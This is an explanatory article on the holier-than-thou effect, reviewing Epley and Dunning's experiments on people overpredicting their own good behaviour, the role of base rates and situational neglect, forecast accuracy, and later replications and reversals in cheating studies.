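# The holier-than-thou effect: why people overpredict their own good behaviour and forecast others better

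## What did Epley and Dunning find?

The holier-than-thou effect is people's tendency to predict that they are more likely than their peers to do the right thing, such as giving to charity or cooperating with a stranger. Most of the error is in their predictions about themselves. The psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning reported the effect in 2000, when both were at Cornell University.

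Their experiments compare three numbers. A self-prediction is a person's forecast of what they will do. A peer prediction is a forecast of what others, or one particular other person, will do in the same situation. The actual rate is the share of people who took the action when the situation arose.

Psychologists already knew that most people rate themselves above the average person on desirable traits, which they call the better-than-average effect. It appears for many kinds of traits, but it is strongest for moral ones, according to the evidence reviewed in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*. For example, people rate themselves further above the average person in honesty than in competence. Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?* reports that people also think they are more likely than others to do specific good deeds, such as donating blood or giving up a seat on a crowded bus to a pregnant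 woman.

### Why ratings could not settle it

When most people claim to be better than most people, some of them must be wrong. The usual objection, "we can't all be above average", is slightly imprecise, because most people can beat an average if a few very low scorers pull it down. The error is easier to show with forecasts of a yes-or-no act.

Suppose 200 students in a lecture hall each say whether they will give blood next week and guess what share of the hall will. The share who say yes is one forecast of the turnout, and the average guess is another. If 160 students (80%) say yes and the average guess is 50%, at least one forecast is wrong, but the students can't tell which from those two numbers alone.

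Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, set out two rival explanations for the effect. People may be too cynical about their peers while seeing themselves accurately, or they may flatter themselves while seeing their peers accurately. Survey ratings are consistent with both, so telling them apart requires counting how many people actually do the good deed. If 80% of the hall gives blood, matching the students' predictions about themselves, they were too cynical about their peers. If 50% does, matching their predictions about their peers, they were flattering themselves. A turnout of 65% would mean they made both errors.

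### Flowers, games and five dollars

Epley and Dunning's abstract describes four studies of this kind, then two on a possible cause, but gives no percentages. The percentages below for the first two studies come from *The paradox of knowing* (2013), in which Dunning later summarised his laboratory's work. The dollar averages for the third come from *The Faults of Others* (2006), a book chapter in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt retold the experiments.

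The first study used Daffodil Day, an annual sale at Cornell in aid of the American Cancer Society. According to Dye's ABC News column *Science Behind 'Holier-Than-Thou'* (2010), Epley asked some 250 students in a classroom about a month before the sale whether they would buy a daffodil and how many of the others would. 83% said they would buy one, and they expected 56% of their peers to do so. When the researchers returned to the classroom a couple of days after the sale, 43% said they had bought one.

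Because these were the same students, at most 43 of every 83 who said they would buy did so. At least 40 of the 83, nearly half, did not.

The 43% figure comes from the students' own reports. People who overstate their generosity in advance may well overstate it afterwards too, so the true figure may have been lower. The first round of questions may also have increased sales. Dunning told Dye that people who have called themselves generous then have to live up to it. Both effects would make the self-predictions look too accurate.

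A more serious worry is that a month is a long time. A student can sincerely mean to buy a daffodil and then forget, have no cash, or never walk past a stall. That would be bad planning, which has little to do with moral vanity. Dye also fairly wonders whether buying a daffodil tests anyone's ethics.

The second study is much harder to explain away like this, because it took place in a laboratory, with money on the table. Epley and Dunning used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to betray the other, without knowing what the other will choose. With made-up amounts, it might work like this:

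- If both cooperate, each gets $3.
- If both betray, each gets $1.
- If one betrays and the other cooperates, the betrayer gets $4 and the cooperator nothing.

In a prisoner's dilemma game, betraying a partner paid a dollar more than cooperating, whatever the partner did, but two betrayers earned less than two cooperators. 84% of participants said they would cooperate, and they expected 64% of others to do so. When the researchers ran the game for real, 61% cooperated, and forgetting can't explain why this was lower than participants predicted for themselves.

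Dunning says the laboratory generally collects forecasts from one group and then places an equivalent group in the actual situation. This design is reasonable because it compares averages, so it does not need the same people twice. It also means that the people who act have made no public forecast to live up to.

In the third study, the researchers paid students $5 for taking part in an experiment, then asked how much of the money they and others would have donated if they had received a particular charitable appeal. On average, students said they would give $2.44 and that others would give $1.83. When the researchers re-ran the study with a real request, the average gift was $1.53.

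| What students forecast | Self-prediction | Peer prediction | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buying a charity daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Average gift out of a $5 fee | $2.44 | $1.83 | $1.53 |

The donation result rests on very few people. The university's press release, *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (2001), reports that students gave $19.89 in total and would have given $31.72 had they matched their predictions. Dividing those totals by the averages of $1.53 and $2.44 gives exactly thirteen students in both cases. In a group that small, one student giving the whole $5 instead of nothing moves the average by 38 cents. That is more than the 30 cents between the peer prediction and the actual gifts, so this study cannot show whether students judged their peers correctly or a little too kindly. The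 91-cent error in the self-prediction is more robust, though three such students would eliminate it. The result would be weak evidence on its own, but it is worth including because it agrees with the other two.

All three peer predictions were too high. Cynicism about classmates therefore can't explain the results, because cynical students would have predicted worse behaviour than actually occurred. These students somewhat overestimated how well their classmates would behave and far overestimated how well they would behave themselves. Some retellings also overstate the accuracy of the peer predictions. Carey calls them "dead-on accurate", which is about right for the game (3 points out) but wrong for the daffodils (13 points out). Epley and Dunning's own phrase, "considerably more accurate", is a better description.

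In the remaining experiment on behaviour, presumably the fourth, students could do a hard, time-consuming task themselves or assign it to someone else. That person was another undergraduate for some students and, for others, a 10-year-old girl who would presumably struggle with it. According to the Cornell University News Service, many students predicted that they would take on the task, particularly to spare the girl. Most of those who faced the real decision took the easier job, and they were just as likely to do so when the hard one went to the girl.

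The students who made forecasts overestimated how well they would behave, and they also expected their behaviour to depend on who would suffer. Among the students who had to choose, who would suffer made no difference. The press release has no percentages for this study, so it is hard to say how large the error was.

A study of voting is often reported alongside these, but it probably comes from a second paper that Epley and Dunning published in 2006. Dunning's 2013 article reports that 90% of eligible students in a psychology class said they would vote in a presidential election, that peers with a little information about them expected 67% to, and that 61% did. He attributes this to Study 2 of the 2000 paper, but a paragraph later he attributes the prisoner's dilemma to Study 2 as well. Haidt also describes the prisoner's dilemma as the second study. Dye reports a voting study with different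 figures (84%, 67% and 68%) and places it before "the November national election". If that was the election of November 2000, the study came too late for a paper that appeared in December. Dunning (2006), in *Strangers to ourselves?*, cites the two papers together for a list of acts that includes voting, which may explain the confusion. The main finding is unaffected, since the peer prediction was more accurate in both versions.

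### Showing people the base rate

If students can predict fairly well what other Cornell students will do, why don't they use that knowledge to predict their own behaviour?

They would be using a base rate, which is how often people in a relevant group do something, as their starting point for forecasting one case. The last two studies tested whether people use base rates differently for themselves and for others. Haidt describes one of them in detail and calls it the cleverest of the set.

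The researchers told a new group of students about the donation experiment, including its $5 fee and charitable appeal. Each student predicted how much they would have given if asked, and how much other Cornell students would have given on average. As before, they predicted that they would be much more generous than the others. The researchers then showed them the real participants' donations, which averaged $1.53, one at a time. The students could then revise both predictions.

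They lowered their predictions of what others would give. They left their predictions of what they themselves would give where they were. (Haidt reports the direction of the change in the peer predictions, without the amounts.)

The students lowered their predictions for their peers after seeing the donations, which shows that they took in the evidence and believed it. Had they ignored the donations altogether, the explanation could have been boredom, or suspicion that the researchers had invented the figures. The students used the evidence to predict other people's behaviour but not their own. Because they lowered their predictions for others and kept their own the same, they ended up claiming a larger moral lead than they had before they saw any data.

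This was not obviously irrational for any one student. Someone who regularly gives to charity could see a row of small donations and correctly conclude that other people are stingier than they had thought, without changing their prediction about themselves. The error shows up only in the average, because the students came from the same university as the donors and, as a group, could not be more generous than people like themselves. Even a regular giver should probably have lowered their own prediction a little, unless they were so sure of themselves that they could learn nothing from other people's reactions to the same appeal.

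However, the students in this study never had the chance to give away real money, so it measures how people revise their forecasts, not how accurate those forecasts were. The evidence that their self-predictions were too high comes from the same thirteen donors. Epley and Dunning cautiously concluded that the difference in accuracy arises "in part" because people are unwilling to consult base rates about themselves, which leaves room for other causes.

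### How far the design reaches

Dunning's later work complicates the findings about peer predictions. In *Predicting Persons’ Versus a Person’s Goodness*, Critcher and Dunning asked 91 Yale undergraduates about academic honesty in what they presented as a survey of more than 41,000 students. Some estimated what percentage of the students had been honest over the previous 30 days, and their average answer was 48%. Others estimated the chance that LB, one randomly selected student, had been honest, and they averaged 62%. The two answers should be the same, since LB could be anyone in the survey.

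The accuracy of a peer prediction therefore depends partly on how the researcher words the question, and the 14-point difference here is about as large as the whole error in the daffodil peer predictions. The wording may also explain some of the gap between self-predictions and peer predictions. A self-prediction is about one person, while the peer predictions for the daffodils and the game were about a percentage of people, so some of the gap may come from thinking about an individual instead of a group and have nothing to do with the self. But the wording of the peer question doesn't affect the error in the self-predictions, which missed the actual rates by 40 and 23 points.

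It is also possible that some students never believed their own forecasts. They could tell a researcher they would give to charity without having to donate anything, and comparing averages can't distinguish students who were fooling themselves from those who were trying to make a good impression.

The participants were students at one American university, and behaving well would have meant giving up only the price of a flower, a few dollars or a tedious hour. Larger stakes might widen the gap between forecast and conduct by increasing the temptation, or narrow it by making people think harder before they forecast.

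Finally, these results all describe groups. In Epley and Dunning's study, the share of students who said they would buy a daffodil was 40 percentage points higher than the share who did, but some students correctly predicted that they would buy one. Even though the class's predictions were far too high on average, each student may still have known a good deal about how they differed from their classmates.

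## Why can a base rate beat self-knowledge?

Epley and Dunning's students knew far more about themselves than about their classmates, yet they predicted their classmates' behaviour more accurately. This is probably because people use different information for the two forecasts. They predict others by thinking about circumstances, such as whether the stall is on the way to class or whether anyone else is buying, but predict themselves by thinking about what they intend to do and what kind of person they are.

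Good intentions are evidence of how a person will act, but nearly everyone has them, including people who end up doing nothing. People who predict their own behaviour from their intentions leave out the pressures they expect to influence everyone else. They understand human nature fairly well but exempt themselves from it, a habit Dunning calls "misguided exceptionalism".

### Leaving out the situation

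*Why we're better at predicting other people's behaviour than our own* (Jarrett, 2012) summarises three experiments in which the psychologists Emily Balcetis and Dunning tested this explanation. In one, they described to students a scene in which a research assistant spills a box of jigsaw pieces. The student is alone in one version and sitting in a group of three in the other. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people help less in groups, because everyone waits to see what the others do.

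The students estimated how likely they were to help in each version, and what percentage of other students would. The researchers then staged the accident in front of different students. Dunning gives the results:

| | Alone | In a group | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-prediction | about 90% | about 90% | almost none |
| Peer prediction | 72% | 50% | down 22 points |
| Actual rate | 50% | 23% | down 27 points |

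The students' predictions for their peers were much too high in both versions, but they predicted fairly accurately how much a group would affect those peers. They didn't think it would affect them, so the error in their self-predictions grew from 40 points to 67 when the group was added. Vanity alone doesn't explain that growth very well, because students who thought themselves nicer than everyone else by a fixed amount would have lowered their predictions for themselves and their peers equally.

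Showing students both versions may have hinted that there should be a difference, but they had the same hint when they predicted their own behaviour.

The other two experiments had similar results. Students put in a bad mood by a boring video gave 23% less to charity, and students who could mark their own quiz anonymously cheated more. According to Jarrett, the students making forecasts expected both effects in their peers, though they underestimated the size of both, and expected neither in themselves.

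People do seem to notice the situation once they are in it, but by then it is too late to help the forecast. In earlier work by Balcetis and Dunning, people predicting who would give to charity attributed giving to character. Once they faced a real request themselves, they attributed it to the circumstances.

This blind spot can also lead people to turn down help that would work. Koehler, White and John argue in *Good Intentions, Optimistic Self-Predictions, and Missed Opportunities* (2010) that self-predictions closely follow current intentions and largely miss whatever makes an intention easier to carry out. In an experiment that Dunning describes, they offered people a service that would give them savings tips and constantly monitor their finances. The participants expected the service to make almost no difference to whether they kept to their budgets, because they thought sticking to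 a budget depended on how much they wanted to save.

People whom the researchers randomly assigned to the service were about 11% more likely to meet their goals. Another group had guessed that the effect on other people would be 17%. That guess was too high, but anyone who applied it to themselves would have signed up and benefited.

The same difference appears in predictions that don't involve virtue. Dunning and the psychologist Erik Helzer had students predict exam scores. Students relied heavily on the score they were aiming for when predicting their own, but relied on past results when predicting someone else's, and past results were the better guide.

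Helzer and Dunning also asked people whether past results or aspirations were more useful for prediction. People preferred past results when predicting someone else, but thought their own aspirations would be more helpful to someone predicting them. This suggests that lack of other information isn't the only reason people rely on past results when predicting strangers. Treating a plan as a forecast is enough to produce the error, though vanity may also play a part, since a good exam score is flattering.

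### Remembering is not enough

People who neglect their own history may not forecast better when reminded of it. Buehler et al. (1994) give a reason in their paper on the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their tasks will take. People often know that their past forecasts were unrealistic, but they keep this general knowledge separate from what they expect of the next task, and remain too optimistic after repeated failures.

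In *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, And Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, Rogers and Aida (2013) directly tested the effect of reminding people of their past voting. They matched 29,403 interviews from seven pre-election surveys to official turnout records, so their results don't depend on people admitting they didn't vote. In the Wisconsin survey, callers asked a random subset of respondents whether they had voted in a recent election and then whether they would vote in the next one. The others heard the questions in the reverse order.

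About 80% correctly remembered whether they had voted, so most had the information they needed. Recalling it before making the forecast made no difference. Of those who did so, 80.4% forecast their own turnout correctly, against 80.3% of the others. The reminder was very light, and a stronger one might have more effect. Still, the result suggests that having their record in mind is not enough, and that people need to start the forecast from it.

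### Two ways to be wrong

So far, "accurate" has mostly meant that the average forecast was close to the actual rate. The gap between the two is called bias. Forecasts can also differ in discrimination, which is how well they separate people who will act from people who won't, whatever the average forecast is.

A weather forecaster who says "30%" every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, has no bias and no discrimination. A second forecaster, who always gives rainy days a higher chance of rain than dry days but puts every figure 20 points too high, has excellent discrimination and a large bias. The second forecaster is more useful because anyone who knows about the extra 20 points can subtract them.

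In the voting study that Dunning reports, 90% of students said they would vote and 61% did, a bias of 29 points, compared with 6 for the peer predictions. One could still expect self-predictions to distinguish voters from non-voters much better than peer predictions do.

They were barely better. In one of the laboratory's voting studies, peers received just five pieces of information about a student's view of the election. Their predictions had a correlation of .48 with actual voting, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The students' own predictions managed .51. (This may not be the study with the 90% figure. If 90% of people say yes, 10% say no and 61% vote, the correlation can't exceed .42, so the students must have given finer-grained answers or taken part in a different study.)

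Self-knowledge still helped to tell people apart. Epley and Dunning's 2006 paper, *The mixed blessings of self-knowledge in behavioral prediction*, is subtitled "Enhanced discrimination but exacerbated bias". A stranger who knows nothing about two students has to give them the same forecast, while the students' own forecasts can often distinguish the one who cares about the election from the one who doesn't. But self-knowledge also pushes both forecasts up. The peers with five facts got nearly all of the benefit, and if their forecasts were like those in the first study, they avoided most of the upward bias.

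Friends and relatives can have the opposite combination of strengths. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge*, the psychologist Simine Vazire reports that they described her participants more favourably than the participants described themselves. They rated people too highly overall, but they were better than the participants at telling who was more intelligent or creative.

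### What the bias costs

The daffodil sale shows roughly how much overconfidence can hurt a forecast. In a group of 100 students matching the study's percentages, 83 would say they will buy a daffodil, 17 would say they won't, and 43 would buy one.

Mean squared error is a common way to score such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with a purchase counted as 1 and no purchase as 0. Lower scores are better. A "yes" counts as a forecast of 1, so it scores 0 if the student buys and 1 if not.

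At least 40 of the 83 who said yes didn't buy, so the mean squared error was at least 40 ÷ 100, or 0.40. Now ignore what each student said and give everyone the peer prediction of 56%:

(43 × 0.44² + 57 × 0.56²) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.26

This forecast took no account of who anyone was, but it still scored much better than the students' own answers.

This comparison is a little unfair to the students, though, because a yes-or-no answer is scored as complete certainty, and squared error penalises false certainty heavily. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% for everyone would score 0.25, slightly better than the peer prediction. If the peer prediction also had to be a yes or a no, it would be "yes" for everyone and wrong 57 times, while the students' answers could have been wrong as few as 40 times.

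So the students' answers may well have contained useful information. The mistake was to take a "yes" at face value, when someone who said it had at most a 52% chance of buying (43 out of 83). In the best case for self-knowledge, where every buyer had said yes, a forecaster could give 52% to those who said yes and 0% to those who said no. That would beat even the true base rate:

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
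|---|---|
| Each student's own yes or no, at best | 0.40 |
| 56% for everyone (the peer prediction) | 0.26 |
| 50% for everyone | 0.25 |
| 43% for everyone (the actual rate) | 0.245 |
| 52% for "yes" and 0% for "no", at best | 0.21 |

Nobody could have made the last two forecasts before the sale, because they use its result. But a student the following year could have used both, and the last row shows the benefit of combining a base rate with what people say about themselves. Their answers help show which students are more likely to buy, and the base rate shows how far to trust a "yes".

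### Forecasting yourself

The first step is to choose a reference class, the group of similar cases used to calculate the base rate. Suppose an American in 2008 wanted to predict whether they would vote in the presidential election. In Rogers and Aida's surveys, 84% of the respondents who could be matched to turnout records voted, which is a reasonable starting point.

A narrower reference class often gives a better forecast. If someone voted in neither of the last two general elections but now feels almost certain to vote, the right comparison is with other people in that position, about 65% of whom voted. The person's certainty is no reason to forecast above 65%, because everyone in the class felt it too.

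A person's own record can matter more than what they say they will do. Rogers and Aida's figures allow a comparison between people who said they would vote but had skipped both of the previous elections, and people who said they wouldn't but had voted in both:

| Election | Said yes, had voted in neither | Said no, had voted in both |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 presidential | 65% voted | 76% voted |
| 2009 New Jersey | 40% voted | 66% voted |
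| 2011 Wisconsin recall | 56% voted | 82% voted |

In all three elections, habitual voters who said they would stay at home were more likely to vote than habitual non-voters who said they would turn out. Only 70 to 122 habitual voters in each election said they would stay at home, and some may have said so just to end the call, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Stated intentions still added a little. In 2008, past voting explained 10.8% of the variation in turnout by a standard statistical measure, intentions explained 4.0%, and the two together explained 12.3%. (All three calculations also took account of age and gender.)

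People can easily choose a reference class that flatters them. "People who care about this as much as I do" will give a pleasing answer, but nobody has measured that group's rate. It is better to choose the class before looking up its rate, and to prefer one with a decent number of cases. If there are no figures, a guess about what other people would do is a fair substitute. It should be a guess about a percentage of people, since Critcher and Dunning's honesty survey suggests that guesses about one person come out higher.

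The next step is to adjust the base rate modestly for specific evidence. A good test is whether the same fact would change a forecast about a stranger. A forecast of whether a stranger will vote would change if their polling station had moved across town or a neighbour had arranged to give them a lift. "I really mean it this time" mostly fails the test, because so many of the people who didn't follow through meant it as well.

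Finally, someone else's forecast can help, even a stranger's. Bownds (2016), in *predicting whether you are going to vote*, reproduces the abstract of two studies in which campaign callers asked people whether they would vote and then judged whether they would. In the first study, of 4,463 people, most of those who said they would vote did not. People the callers rated "100% likely to vote" were twice as likely to vote as those they rated unlikely.

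People who know the forecaster well may predict even better. Dunning cites research in which room-mates and parents predicted how long a student's romance would last better than the student did. He also cites a study in which ratings by supervisors and peers predicted trainee surgeons' final exam results better than the trainees' own ratings did.

Friends can be too kind, so it helps to give them the facts and ask what usually happens in such cases before mentioning one's plans. Some evidence supports each of these steps, but none of these studies tested them together, so it is hard to say how much better the whole procedure would do.

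### When to trust yourself

Sometimes a person knows a fact that determines what they will do. For example, someone who has booked a flight for election day and has no postal ballot should ignore the 84%. Such facts are usually about circumstances, and an outsider who learned them would change their forecast just as much.

A strong personal record is another good reason for confidence. Of the people in the 2008 surveys who had voted in both previous general elections and felt almost certain to vote again, 93.5% did. Officials record who votes, but nobody keeps a public record of how often someone gives to beggars or admits mistakes at work. For most behaviour, only the person concerned could have a reasonably full record, if they are willing to count their failures.

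Self-knowledge has its clearest advantage with private feelings. Vazire had people give a speech on what they liked and disliked about their bodies, in front of a stern experimenter who told them that experts would evaluate it. Coders watched videos of the speeches for signs of anxiety, such as nervous movements of the hands and mouth. People's ratings of their own anxiety matched these signs better than their friends' ratings did. People also judged their own self-esteem better than their friends did.

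Guesses about other people's feelings can be unreliable. Dunning describes students who have private doubts about heavy drinking, don't realise that others share them, and go along with the crowd. If one of these students used their impression of other students' attitudes as a base rate, that base rate would be wrong.

People can be right about their feelings and still misjudge their own conduct. The Max Planck Institute's *How Well Do People Know Themselves* (2026) reports on a survey of 17 psychologists, who agreed that self-knowledge can be strong in one area and absent in another. It can vary even between everyday habits. Vazire and Matthias Mehl had people wear a recorder that switched on at intervals for four days, then compared the recordings with what the wearers and those close to them had said about the wearers' habits. Both groups were about equally accurate overall, but the wearers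 were better at judging how much they argued, while their friends and families were better at judging how often the wearers went to class.

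## Has the finding held up, and where does it stop?

Most of the experiments that compare moral forecasts with behaviour come from Dunning and his collaborators, so it matters whether other researchers get the same results. The best check would be a direct replication, in which a new team repeats the original procedure with new participants. Ideally the team would also preregister the study by publishing its analysis plan before collecting data.

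There is no known direct replication of Epley and Dunning's 2000 studies, preregistered or not, though one may exist. This gap isn't evidence against the finding, but it is surprising for such a well-known result, since the experiments would be cheap to repeat.

Without a replication, a base rate is a reasonable starting point. The FLoRA Replication Atlas list *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* pairs findings from that journal, which published the 2000 paper, with later attempts to repeat them. It gives a clear outcome for 77 findings published since 2003. Of these, 27 (35%) have only successful replications, 31 have only failures, and 19 have mixed results.

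That starting point is probably too harsh, because about two-fifths of the 77 findings date from 2008 alone, and researchers may prefer to retest results they already doubt. Epley and Dunning's result is also better supported than many of these, since the errors in self-prediction were large and appeared in several kinds of behaviour, although its fame is not a reason to treat it as settled.

Replications of the better-than-average effect don't test whether people overpredict their own good behaviour. For example, Liang, Dondeyne and colleagues (2024), in *Moral vs Agentic Self-Superiority and Self-Esteem*, had 134 Belgian students compare themselves with the average peer on a scale from −3 to +3. The students rated themselves 0.92 points above that peer on moral traits, but only 0.22 points above on traits to do with ability and assertiveness. This confirms that people feel morally superior,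 but the researchers measured no behaviour to compare with the ratings.

### The same idea in other settings

Conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a different procedure, are more encouraging. *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (Balcetis, Dunning and Miller, 2008) examined situations in which people could share out a reward, donate money or avoid being rude. People from individualist cultures, which emphasise personal goals and independence, overestimated how well they would behave in all three. People from collectivist cultures, which emphasise obligations to the group, were generally more accurate about themselves. Both groups predicted their peers' behaviour roughly accurately.

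Comparisons between cultures are hard to interpret because the groups may also differ in wealth or in how they understand the questions. But in a fourth study, the researchers compared collectivists and individualists from the same cultural group, and the collectivists still predicted their own behaviour more accurately.

The error in self-prediction isn't equally strong everywhere. This fits the idea that people mispredict their own behaviour because they exempt themselves from the pressures that affect everyone else. Collectivists, who see themselves mainly as members of a group, may be less inclined to do so. The difference could also mean that collectivists have less desire to think of themselves as exceptionally good.

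Dunning also co-wrote that paper, so support from other researchers is useful. Colman (2019) cites an experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues in which people could give up money to spare others mild electric shocks. People said they would give up more money than they actually did when the shocks were real. Sparing someone pain is also a more serious moral test than buying a daffodil.

Voting is a less clear case. The students in Dunning's laboratory overestimated their own turnout, but Rogers and Aida's title calls vote self-predictions "(misleadingly) unbiased". In their surveys, about as many people wrongly said they would vote as wrongly said they wouldn't, so the average was about right even though many individual forecasts were wrong.

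### When people behave better than they predict

People can also overestimate how much they would cheat. In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011) gave students at the University of Toronto 15 tedious sums and offered $5 to anyone who got at least ten right. They told the students that a software glitch would reveal the answer if they pressed the space bar. The students believed that nobody would know if they pressed it.

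Other students saw the same sums one at a time and said whether they would reveal each answer. On average, they predicted they would cheat on 4.82 of the 15 sums, while the students who took the test cheated on 0.96.

Only 39 students took part in this comparison, but the result has since held up in a much larger test. Simen Bø and Hallgeir Sjåstad repeated it online as a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed their plan before they collected data. According to their abstract, reproduced in *Published in JESP* (Urban, 2024), people in experiments with 1,839 Canadians and 1,381 Americans again cheated less than forecasters predicted for themselves. The differences were fairly large, at 0.69 and 0.72 standard deviations.

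Bø and Sjåstad also tested honesty with a different task, the "mind game", in which only the participant knows whether they guessed correctly. Forecasts in that task almost matched behaviour. The reversal is robust for the sums, but it may not extend to cheating in general.

Teper and colleagues think forecasters fail to imagine how uncomfortable cheating will feel. Students who could cheat had stronger heart and skin responses than students who were only forecasting. The skin responses are weak evidence, though, because they weren't significantly stronger than those of students who did the sums with no chance to cheat. Some of the arousal may have come from doing hard arithmetic.

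Teper describes better evidence in a later essay. When forecasters were led to believe that their hearts were beating fast, their forecasts came closer to what people actually do.

Teper and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Epley and Dunning's. They suggest that emotions in the moment sometimes improve behaviour and sometimes make it worse, and that people predict both effects badly. This is plausible, but it is hard to test without an independent way to predict which effect emotions will have in a new situation.

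Another possibility, which none of these experiments tested, is that people overestimate how much they will do. Buying a flower, helping a stranger and pressing a key to see an answer all take more effort than doing nothing. In the mind game, where lying takes no more effort than telling the truth, the error disappears. But this can't be the whole explanation, because players in the prisoner's dilemma had to choose one of two options and still cooperated less than they had predicted.

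### Too cynical about others

Bø and Sjåstad's participants predicted that other people would cheat much more than they themselves would. The participants overestimated how much others would cheat, according to *About time* (2025), a summary of Bø's thesis from the Norwegian School of Economics.

People cheated less on the sums than forecasters predicted for themselves, and forecasters predicted still more cheating by others. The forecasters felt holier than their peers, but most of their error was in their predictions about those peers. Epley and Dunning's results had counted against the explanation that people mainly misjudge others.

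A lot of other evidence suggests that people expect too much dishonesty. In *Beliefs versus Reality*, Jareef Martuza, Helge Thorbjørnsen and Sjåstad combined 31 comparisons from 11 of their own experiments, with 8,126 responses. Participants could lie anonymously for money, and on average they overestimated the percentage of others who would lie by 13.6 percentage points.

*New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the researchers measured anonymous lying. In most of the experiments, participants thought of a number, saw a die roll, and reported whether they had guessed correctly. The researchers couldn't tell whether any one person had lied, but they could estimate how much the group lied by comparing the total number of reported correct guesses with the number expected by chance.

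If 600 people play, about 100 should guess correctly by luck. If 250 say they did, about 150 of the 500 who guessed wrong, or 30%, must have lied.

The real rate was also about 30%. The researchers asked 285 professional managers, who expected 55%. Some of the error may be caution, because people who aren't sure tend to guess near 50%, and the real rate was well below that. Caution could also explain why students overestimated how many of their peers would help in the helping study, where few people helped in a group. It doesn't explain the managers' estimate, which was above 50%.

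All of these participants were Americans recruited online, and Sjåstad worked on both this project and the cheating replication, so an independent team should check the result. Still, this is the best evidence that people can be too cynical, because the researchers compared people's estimates with actual behaviour in a large sample.

*Investigating the relationship between self-perceived moral superiority and moral behavior*, by Tappin and McKay, describes later work in which Dunning and Detlef Fetchenhauer also found excess cynicism. People underestimated how trustworthy others are, which the two researchers traced to lopsided feedback. Someone who lends money too freely will eventually lose some and become more careful, but someone who never lends won't find out how many people would have paid them back, and so stays too distrustful.

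Another line of work is less relevant, though it looks like strong support. Miller and Ratner (1998), in *The disparity between the actual and assumed power of self-interest*, argued that people exaggerate how much self-interest drives others. Brick, Fillon and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, replicated two of Miller and Ratner's studies, with about 800 people in each. In one, participants overestimated how much payment would affect other people's willingness to give blood.

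However, the researchers compared these estimates with what people *said* they would do. If people wrongly believe that circumstances don't affect them, many will say that payment makes no difference to them when it would, so the participants who seemed cynical may have been partly right.

### One person or a percentage

Peer predictions are even harder to judge because they depend on how the question is worded. Critcher and Dunning's students thought better of one random student than of students as a whole. The researchers had made up the survey that the question referred to, so no true figure exists to show which answer was closer.

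Critcher and Dunning considered five explanations for why people predict differently for an individual than for a population, and their six studies supported one. People give more weight to conscience when they think about an individual, and more to social norms and pressure when they think about a population. To illustrate social pressure, they describe a shopper who has no conscience but doesn't steal a chocolate bar because someone might see. To illustrate conscience, they describe another who goes back to pay for a bar the cashier forgot to scan.

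One argument is that people see good deeds as mostly a matter of conscience, but think both conscience and social pressure hold back bad ones. Asking about one person instead of a percentage should therefore change forecasts of giving more than forecasts of stealing. If so, it wouldn't do much to reduce people's cynicism about cheating.

Repeating the experiments from 2000 with every question changed to ask about an individual would show how much of the gap between self-predictions and peer predictions comes from the wording.

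### What moral superiority consists of

"Holier than thou" may not be quite the right name for the feeling. In four experiments by Nadav Klein and Epley, described in Chicago Booth's *"Holier than thou" or less evil than you?*, participants mostly felt less immoral than others rather than more moral. They thought that they would feel worse than others after doing something unethical, and that they were less capable of extreme wrongdoing. The differences were much weaker when Klein and Epley asked about good actions.

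This fits the cheating results well, since people there expected others to behave much worse than they would themselves. It is harder to reconcile with the daffodil results, where students said they were much more likely than others to do good. Perhaps they saw refusing to support a cancer charity as slightly shameful, and so thought of buying a flower as ordinary decency rather than exceptional goodness.

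Tappin and McKay asked how much of this felt superiority people could justify. People know less about the average person than about themselves, so it is reasonable for them to rate the average person more cautiously. Tappin and McKay's method, which they had also used in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, is meant to remove the part of the felt superiority that this caution explains.

Participants rated themselves and the average person on ten moral traits, such as "honest" and "manipulative", and rated how desirable each trait was. The researchers calculated how steeply each participant's ratings rose with desirability. A steeper slope meant a more flattering picture. In the first of two studies, the average slope was 0.74 for self-ratings and 0.19 for ratings of the average person.

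Next, they estimated how an ideal judge would rate themselves, based on their view of the average person and on how similar people's self-ratings are. That slope was 0.22. The total gap therefore splits into two parts:

(0.74 − 0.22) + (0.22 − 0.19) = 0.52 + 0.03 = 0.55

By this measure, people could justify only about 5% of their felt superiority. The second study gave almost the same split.

But the calculation takes people's opinion of the average person as given. If they are too cynical about that person, their self-ratings could be accurate and the method would still count most of the gap as unjustified. The method shows that people's views of themselves and others are inconsistent, but not which view is wrong.

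Tappin and McKay then compared how superior people felt with how they behaved. In the first study, one player could send another up to 20 cents, which the researchers tripled, and the recipient chose how much to send back. In the other study, one player decided how much of 30 cents to give away. Each study had more than 800 participants.

People who felt especially superior were no more or less trusting, trustworthy or generous than anyone else. The stakes were tiny, so a relationship might appear with larger sums. But on this evidence, a general feeling of being a better person hardly helps predict who will behave better. Students' forecasts of whether they would vote were much better at separating voters from non-voters.

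### When a prediction changes what happens

Asking people to predict their behaviour can change it, which psychologists call the self-prophecy effect. People want to live up to what they have said, and the question may also make them think about what they ought to do. This effect may have influenced behaviour in the daffodil study.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 people volunteer when a charity calls without warning. Another 100 are first asked to predict whether they would volunteer. Fifty say they would, and 30 do when the call comes. Making the prediction led ten more people to volunteer, but the forecast was still 20 points too high for the group that made it, and 30 points too high for the group that was never asked to predict.

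Researchers who want to know how accurately people predict their own behaviour should therefore have one group make the predictions and observe what a separate group does. A charity that wants volunteers might do better to ask everyone to predict whether they will volunteer.

Promises can have a similar effect. NHH's *Essays on unethical behaviour* summarises an experiment in which a non-binding promise of honesty reduced lying for money by about 30% in both the United States and Norway. A promise is a stronger commitment than a prediction, so a prediction alone would probably reduce lying less.

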